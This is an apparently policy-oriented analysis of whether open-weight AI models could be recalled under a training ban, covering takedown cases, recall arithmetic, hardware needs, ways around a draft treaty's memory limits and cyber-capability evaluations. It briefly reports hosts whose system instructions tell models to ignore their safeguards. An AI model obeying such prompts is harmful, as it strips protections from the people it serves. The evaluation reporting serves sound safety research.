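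Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a family of three models that its researchers announced on Monday, April 15, 2024. The WizardLM team said the largest was the best open model in its own tests of highly complex tasks. Within hours the models were gone from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team apologised on April 16, saying it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reported. By then several people had downloaded the models and uploaded them again. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". The hosting company OctoAI had also begun offering the largest version to customers almost as soon as Microsoft announced it. Microsoft seems to have wanted to pause the release until it finished the test, not delete the models permanently, so this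 wasn't a very determined recall, but a handful of people had made one impossible within a few hours.

In August 2024, the company Runway took down its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. On Hugging Face, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. Software that looked for the model at its old address stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 wanted to train the model on new images but got an error message and assumed there was a problem with the licence. Someone replied with the address of another repository that had the same content. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, labels a further copy a mirror of Runway's page. An undated page from the hosting company DeepInfra also offers the model.

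Runway's right to the model had been in doubt earlier. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the original page, Hugging Face responded to a takedown request by marking the rights as disputed between Runway and another company, Stability AI, while it waited for a formal legal request. A developer may have to show that it holds the rights to a model before it can recall it.

In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had been using to make nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The newest case is less certain because the only source is a little-known site. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, from July 2026 or earlier,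 reports that Microsoft deleted the pages for a family of small image models and that users responded by sharing mirrors.

None of these withdrawals took the model out of circulation, but they're a weak test of what governments could do. The developers sent notices or deleted their own pages, and nobody who kept a copy was threatened with prison or a large fine. The sample is also biased, because people write about a withdrawal when copies turn up elsewhere. If a developer deleted a model that only a few people had downloaded, it could disappear without anyone noticing. The evidence is therefore strong that a developer can't recall a popular model on its own, but much weaker that several states acting together couldn't.

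### The arithmetic of recall

Some simple arithmetic shows how hard even a joint effort would be. Suppose that *n* people and organisations hold copies and that each one deletes its copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that every copy disappears is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. With 1,000 holders who each comply with a probability of 99 percent, this gives

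0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.000043

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive.

| Holders | Chance that no copy survives, *p* = 0.99 | Average number of survivors | Chance that no copy survives, *p* = 0.999 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 100 | 0.0045% | 10 |

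For a complete recall from 1,000 holders to have an even chance of success, each holder would have to comply with a probability of about 99.93 percent. Few laws achieve compliance close to that. R1 may well have more than 1,000 holders. If one in 10,000 of its downloads led to a separate, lasting copy, which is purely an assumption, it would have about 2,500.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because holders influence each other. A single law or frightening news story could persuade thousands of companies to delete their copies at the same time, which makes complete recall more likely than the formula suggests. But some holders are much less willing to comply than others. A university would probably delete its copy on request, whereas an intelligence agency or a criminal group might never do so. However the holders influence each other, the chance that all the copies disappear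 can't be higher than the chance that the most stubborn holder deletes its own. If a government with a copy of R1 has only a 1 percent chance of ever deleting it, the chance of a complete recall is at most 1 percent.

The formula also leaves out any copying after a recall. One surviving copy can become a thousand again within days, so the recall would have to continue indefinitely. Nobody could confirm that it had succeeded, because inspectors can check that declared disks are empty but can't rule out undeclared ones.

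### Where the claim is weaker

Small models account for most downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, among the models on Hugging Face whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1 percent. These counts include many simple tools that only sort or label text. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand follow, about three quarters of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models from six of its competitors, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

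A very large model can be popular without many people holding a copy. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27.2 percent of the open-model tokens processed through OpenRouter, but Lambert and Brand saw no corresponding rise in its downloads from Hugging Face, because its users were sending requests to a few hosts. For a model like this, *n* might be in the hundreds rather than the hundreds of thousands, and many of the holders would be companies that a government could identify. The most capable open models are generally among the largest, so the models that would worry regulators most are probably the least difficult to recall.

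R1 fits on an ordinary external drive, so someone who could never run it at home can keep it for years and pass it on to someone who can. If 100 people held copies and each had a 99 percent chance of complying with a recall, a complete recall would still fail more often than it succeeded.

Many copies will also be lost through neglect. In the summer of 2026, 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Weights don't wear out, but disks fail, people close their accounts, and new software stops supporting old file formats. ZXC172 warns visitors to *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archived copy of Runway's model, that it is several generations out of date. Most people delete old models because better ones have replaced them. If a ban stopped better models from coming out, the best released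 ones would become more valuable to keep, and people would probably look after them more carefully.

Some of the less popular models would still be lost through neglect. Twenty years into a ban, someone who wanted to run one of the hundreds of thousands of obscure derivatives might find that nobody had kept a copy. This would help a ban only a little, since people will tend to keep the capable models.

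Distribution is also concentrated. Hugging Face has more than 3 million public models, and Lambert and Brand call it the primary destination for open models. Even organisations that publish everything they make depend on it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on download speed (Ai2 2026). A developer who had to leave would struggle to replace that much free capacity. If Hugging Face, ModelScope, GitHub and the main cloud hosts all removed a model, most people who wanted it wouldn't know where to look. The section "What law can still forbid once weights are public" covers whether governments can compel these hosts to remove models.

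Removing a model from the main sites is much more achievable than recalling it. Removal reduces the number of people who use the model, but the model still exists. GitHub's treatment of the 403 LLaMA repositories shows that a large site can remove copies quickly once it decides to. The main weakness, as the Civitai case shows, is that users move to whichever large site has looser rules, so the sites would need to act together. They would also have to look for quantised and fine-tuned versions as well as exact copies, and uploaders could give files misleading names.

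Suppression would also make the remaining copies harder to trust. While a developer's page is up, a user can compare a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the official one. Once the page is gone, someone who finds a file called DeepSeek-R1 on an unfamiliar site can't easily tell whether it is the original, a weaker version or a tampered one, unless they trust whoever saved the old fingerprints. A company might then give up, but a government laboratory that downloaded R1 in 2025 would not have this problem.

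## What hardware it takes to run a released model

Running a model takes a machine that can hold all of it in memory and read it quickly. An ordinary laptop can run a small model, but Kimi K3 normally needs a rack of data-centre chips. Weights can be copied for free, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a ban can act most directly on hardware.

### How much memory a model needs

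For a model with *P* billion weights stored at *b* bits each, the memory in gigabytes is

memory = *P* × *b* ÷ 8 + working memory

The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Running the model also takes working memory, which mostly holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Working memory grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using the model at once. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model's 405 billion weights take 810 GB at 16 bits each, but it needs about 1,053 GB to run. A server with eight H100 chips holds only 640 GB, so its owner must either shrink the model or split it across two servers.

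Quantisation, the usual way to shrink a model, rounds each weight to a much coarser scale. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. To limit the loss of accuracy, the software gives each small group of weights its own scaling factor, which fits the 16 values to that group's range. The software company Red Hat made a 4-bit version of an earlier Moonshot model that needs about 75 percent less memory and disk space (*Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, 2025). Models usually lose little quality at 4 bits but more at lower precision.

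Most of the largest open models are also mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them at a time, plus two that it always uses. For each token, it therefore computes with 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 percent. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts and the program has to have all of them ready.

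A dense model, by contrast, uses every weight for every token. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal site about running models at home, compares the dense Qwen 3.6 27B with mixture-of-experts models that activate about 3 billion weights per token. In April 2026 the dense model beat all of them, including one with 80 billion weights, on benchmarks, but it generated text the most slowly.

### Three models and the 1,280 GB limit

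The MIRI draft agreement would let people keep up to 1,280 GB of unmonitored accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The table applies the rule above to three released models, leaving out working memory.

| Model | Weights | Used per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Copies in 1,280 GB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | all | 30 GB | 15 GB | 7.5 GB | 170 |
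| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 0 |

At 4 bits, Qwen3 14B fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and leaves room for other programs. The laptop's owner uses less than one percent of the draft's allowance, and no limit that allows ordinary computers could rule out this setup. The research institute Epoch AI provides the weight count for Qwen3 14B, and the blog post *Is the Future of AI Local?* provides the figures for DeepSeek.

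DeepSeek-R1 is too big for almost any home computer but fits easily under the limit. Six H100s can hold a 4-bit copy with some working memory. A full cluster of 16 can hold the model at 8 bits, the precision at which DeepSeek published most of the weights, with about 600 GB free. As 凤凰网 pointed out, most people who said in early 2025 that they were running DeepSeek at home were using one of R1's distilled models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion weights.

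K3 is over the limit even at 4 bits, which is roughly the size at which Moonshot AI published it. The release uses a format called MXFP4, which stores weights as 4-bit numbers in groups that share a scaling factor. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The scaling factors probably account for part of the difference from the 1,400 GB in the table, and some parts of the model may have kept more precise numbers. The weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Moonshot also simulated the rounding during post-training, from supervised fine-tuning onward, to train the model to work at this precision, so there is no 16-bit original that a user could shrink by 75 percent.

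K3 doesn't need a whole data centre. Dell's copy of the model page lists one of its servers, the XE9780, as compatible. The server holds eight Nvidia B300 chips. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a guide by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 268 GB of usable memory per chip, which makes about 2,100 GB in total. Under the draft, this single server would have to be in a declared facility.

### Compressing K3 further, or running it slowly

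K3's weights fit into 1,280 GB only if they are stored at less than 3.7 bits each, or at about 3 bits to leave 200 GB for working memory. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version on Hugging Face, stores them at 2.5 bits, which takes about 875 GB and leaves around 400 GB free on 16 H100s. Its makers call it the first public showcase of their method, which rounds each group of weights to unevenly spaced values fitted to that group, instead of evenly spaced ones. K3 was never trained for such coarse rounding and probably loses some ability. Still, the draft's memory limit only prevents people from running K3 as published, and they could run a compressed version like this one.

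The limit also counts only accelerator memory, and the draft doesn't restrict ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper. In November 2026, *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build* (Downing, 2026) described a hobbyist's server that ran K3 at 3.11 tokens per second. Most of the model sat in Optane, a discontinued Intel product that is slower than normal memory but comes in large sizes. Moving nearly half of the model into a faster RAM drive had raised the speed by 41 percent. The server's two gaming cards total well under one H100-equivalent, so no threshold in the draft would apply to it.

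The speed is low because the computer must read every active weight from memory for each new token. For a single conversation, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ (active weights × bits ÷ 8)

K3's 104 billion active weights take up 52 GB at 4 bits each, so running at 3.11 tokens per second means reading about 160 GB per second. An H200 chip can read 4,800 GB per second, about 30 times as much. Wing cites Nvidia's evidence of how much memory matters. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it runs a 70-billion-weight Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast.

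At 3.11 tokens per second, a 5,000-token answer takes 27 minutes. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it replies, so answers of that length are common. Running nonstop, the hobbyist's machine could produce about 270,000 tokens a day. That is far too slow for a business, but someone who wants help with one hard problem could wait for the answer.

### How much work 16 chips can do

Tokens per second is a better measure of a cluster's capacity than the number of model copies it can hold, because one copy can serve many users. The software can read the weights once and apply them to many conversations at the same time, which engineers call batching. So an operator with 16 H100s would probably load one copy of R1, or perhaps two, and use the remaining memory to serve more people.

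The highest published figure for R1 comes from a much larger system. In a round of the MLPerf industry benchmark, Nvidia connected 288 GB300 chips and reached about 2.49 million tokens per second, The Decoder reported. That is roughly 8,600 per chip. The test was offline, meaning all the requests were available from the start and nobody was waiting for an answer. Chips of this generation also count for more under the draft. A B300 equals about 3.4 H100s by its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, so an undeclared cluster could contain only four B300s. The memory limit would also allow only four B300s, compared with nine H200s or seven B200s.

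Four chips at the MLPerf rate would produce about 35,000 tokens per second. This is an upper bound, because part of Nvidia's speed came from spreading the experts over many chips, and four chips can't do that nearly as well. Operators must also trade total output against speed for each user. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut the output of each chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. One chip could serve more than 200 users at the slower speed, but each user needed more than one chip at the faster speed.

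A cautious guess for an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running R1 is 3,500 tokens per second, a tenth of the upper bound. That is about 300 million tokens a day, or enough for 140 simultaneous conversations at 25 tokens per second each, which is faster than most people read. The upper bound would support 1,400 conversations. The true number could lie anywhere in this range, depending mainly on the software and the length of the conversations.

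Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants the model for. A person who needs working code for one exploit, or an explanation of a laboratory method, needs very few tokens. A government that wanted thousands of copies to work on AI research around the clock, or a group attacking many targets at once, would need a great many. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a 16-chip cluster has about a millionth of it. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* similarly says of K3 that weights without computing power don't give most people frontier AI. Scher and colleagues assume that a released model could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Even if they are wrong, each small hidden cluster could contribute only a modest amount of such work.

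Buying enough hardware to run a model at high volume is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, several times the number needed to hold the weights. The Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimated that these would cost more than 17 million yuan, or about 2.4 million dollars, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Moonshot's service charges 15 dollars per million output tokens. A company would have to generate about 160 billion output tokens before the service cost as much as the chips, even without counting electricity, so most law-abiding users will rent rather than buy.

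### What people can run at home, and what they do run

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. Anyone with an Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under 2,500 dollars, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52. At 4 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up less than 16 GB, which is under half of the card's memory. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag behind the frontier may be somewhat longer.

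Epoch AI has since updated its estimate for open models of every size in *Open-weight models*, but its comparison for single gaming cards still ends with models from August 2025. More recent evidence comes from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article by a Hugging Face user. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open model that would run on it went from a score of 10 on the Artificial Analysis index, for Llama 3 70B, to 47, for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash compressed to around 2 bits. The score of 47 is probably for the uncompressed model, so the laptop version may be weaker. The article describes the increase as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling the score doesn't mean doubling intelligence.

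Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026, within about 18 months.

A ban on training would break this trend, because nearly all of the gain on the laptop came from new models. Llama 3 70B is no more capable on the 2026 MacBook than it was in 2024. After a ban, home users could still catch up with larger released models through better compression, and through distillation if people do it illegally or below the thresholds. Those gains would end once home machines could run the best models released before the ban.

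The best evidence of what people actually run is a survey by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. A little over 30 percent of them were in China, according to the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News (2026).

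Of these hosts, 36 percent appeared in the survey only once, while the 13 percent (about 23,000) that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 percent of all sightings. The total may count some machines several times because home internet addresses change. But the scan could not detect anyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used other software, so the real number of people running their own models is probably much larger than 175,000.

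The models on these hosts were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26 percent of hosts, followed by 1 to 7 billion. Nearly three quarters of the quantised versions used 4 bits per weight. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, none of them new. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safeguards. Between 16 and 19 percent of the hosts couldn't be traced to a type of network, and many of the rest were on home connections, where no cloud company could switch them off. A ban would be very hard to enforce on these hosts, but their models are also the least capable of those likely to stay in use after a ban.

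### What a long ban would do to the hardware

If a ban lasts for decades, today's chips will wear out. Article VI of the MIRI draft would require tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, so that hidden clusters couldn't replace their worn-out chips. The Executive Council could also limit annual production to what is needed for replacement and modest expansion. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the chips. If tracking failed, the drafters would consider banning new AI chips altogether.

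They put the life of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", but this probably describes how long chips stay worth using, not how long they work, so unmonitored hardware could last longer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon spread the cost of their chips over six years. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, the analyst Dylan Patel argued that a chip might be obsolete by then even if it still works, because Nvidia releases a much better one about every 18 months. Under a ban on better chips, old ones would keep their value and owners would have more reason to repair them.

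Physical failure would still reduce the stock. The table below shows how many of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents would survive without replacement at two assumed failure rates.

| Chips failing each year (assumed) | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% (10.2 million) | 36% (6.1 million) |
| 15% | 20% (3.4 million) | 4% (0.7 million) |

Even in the worst of these cases, 20 years of wear would leave enough chips for more than 40,000 clusters of 16, though most would be in monitored facilities. Wear therefore reduces the amount of work people can do with the models much more than it reduces access to them. Delaying a ban would leave more computing capacity in place, because the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

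Smuggling would slow the decline as well. Epoch found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would buy about 6,000 clusters of 16 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. A treaty with inspectors in the chip factories should prevent more smuggling than the current export controls do, but its enforcers would have to contend with the same incentives to smuggle.

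More efficient software would also offset the losses. If 15 percent of chips fail each year, inference software has to improve by about 18 percent a year to keep total output constant. Recent gains have been larger. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, although part of this came from new models and chips, which a ban would stop or slow. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes software as improving every day and hardware as improving in yearly jumps. Nvidia claims recent improvements made the old Llama 3.1 405B run 1.5 times as fast on servers. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Better software explains some of that difference, as do chips better suited to inference.

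These gains can't continue forever on a fixed set of chips, since the computer still has to read the active weights from memory. But the gains last, because an efficient program spreads as easily as a set of weights. A programmer can also improve it further on a home computer.

Small models depend least on hardware the treaty would track. The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a gaming card falls below that. Laptops, phones and gaming cards would remain on sale, so people could keep replacing the machines that run a model like Qwen3 14B throughout the ban.

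## How capable the released models are

By most recent measurements, the best open-weight models are about as capable as the best closed models were four to eight months earlier. This lag largely determines how capable the already released models would be if a ban took effect on a given day. The estimates vary partly because the lag differs from one ability to another and partly because each group of testers measures it differently.

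### General ability

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The table shows some of the scores.

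| Model | Release | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | closed | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | closed | 159.4 |

Epoch's estimates of an 8-point gap and a four-month lag don't quite match. The closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should correspond to about seven months. Part of the reason may be that the frontier moves in jumps, so an open model can match a closed one from four months earlier while a newer closed model is already far ahead. The scores are also uncertain, with a plausible range of 148 to 159 for K2.6.

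Not every open model is close to the most capable models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and it scored 9 points lower than GPT-5. OpenAI's o1 had already scored higher than gpt-oss-120b in December 2024.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a programmer who goes by yaroslavvb measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was further from the frontier than the 3.4-month gap suggests.

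The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI compares models with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

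*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

In CAISI's scoring, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

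CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Open models have also become much cheaper to use relative to closed ones. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

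### Cyber ability

The most detailed tests of open models concern hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to technically minded beginners to others that usually need a security expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

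AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest cyber model even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

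Overall, AISI put open models' lag in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the results don't support conclusions about other abilities or predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest AISI had seen.

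UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 is clearly better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

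K3 did better on the simulated network, reaching step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no human defenders, though, and its designers built in a route that works. Anyone can now download a model with this ability, which only four publicly released closed models had shown before.

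Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In October, Epoch AI ranked it first among open models on a cyber version of its index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. If that lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the closed frontier of January or February, before the April jumps. In Epoch's tests, despite the lag, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

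### Why the estimates differ

| Tester | Open models | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | leading models since January | general ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 months |
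| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open models | assembling IKEA furniture from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and some were not public. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three public sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, slightly more than Opus 4.6. But nearly every strong model scores above 90 on those sets, so they are of little use for comparing strong models.

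Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The company placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, and can choose which scores to publish. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run a machine learning benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Correcting for that would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. The post describes its data as imperfect, so this is suggestive at most.

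Distillation could also make a model's results uneven. K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but did poorly on exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the weakness. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against this kind of work, so a model trained on their outputs would see few good examples of it. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design. The cyber results can't settle the dispute, because a developer that had paid little attention to hacking would get a similar pattern.

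A model's score also depends on how the testers run it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on rented Nvidia chips at 8 bits per weight, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check the setup. Even so, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai. Testers who rely on outside hosts may get a worse version of the model, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

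AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes both the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. In the network simulation, each model could use up to 100 million tokens. At developers' prices, a run of that size costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so about 70 V4 Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run.

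A budget of 100 million tokens can be far out of reach on private hardware. The hobbyist's server described in the previous section, which ran K3 at about 270,000 tokens a day, would take roughly a year to process that many. The actual time would be shorter, because much of the total is text the model has already read and software can reuse some of the earlier work, but the run would still take far too long for most purposes. Sixteen H100s running DeepSeek-R1 could process the same amount in about eight hours at the cautious rate estimated in that section. Published scores measure what a released model can do on good hardware with a generous token budget, and many of the people who could use it under a ban would have neither.

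### What a ban on a given date would leave

The lag leads to a simple rule. If open-weight developers stop publishing on date *T*, then

floor at *T* ≈ closed frontier at (*T* − lag)

If ECI scores rise by a steady 14 points a year, this is the same as subtracting 14 × (lag in months) ÷ 12 from the frontier score.

To check the rule, suppose a ban had taken effect on June 1, 2026. With a four-month lag, the floor would have been the frontier of early February, about 154, which was GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models at the time, scored 151.6. Subtracting Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points from GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4 gives 151.4, a much closer estimate. The match is not very surprising, because Epoch AI calculated that average from models of the same period, but it suggests that four months is too short a lag for this purpose.

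For later dates, the table extends the trend from GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April 2026.

| Ban takes effect | Closed frontier | Floor, 4-month lag | Floor, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | 169 | 164 | 160 |
| January 1, 2028 | 183 | 178 | 174 |

Even with the longer lag, a ban at the start of 2027 would leave open models at about the level of GPT-5.5 Pro. With a six-month lag, they would match the frontier of early July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest closed models. Delaying the ban by a year would raise their level by 14 points, about three times as much as switching from the longest to the shortest lag in the table. The date of a ban therefore matters much more than settling the dispute about the lag.

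The date in the rule is the day publishing stops, which may be later than the day a treaty takes effect. The MIRI draft, for example, lets companies publish closed models they had already trained, and one such release could immediately erase open models' lag behind closed ones. Without such a release or further training, open models would stay behind the last closed ones for as long as the ban lasted.

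The rule also describes general ability, and the floor for a particular skill can be higher or lower. K3's results suggest that the floor for writing exploits was still well below the April 2026 frontier when Moonshot published the weights.

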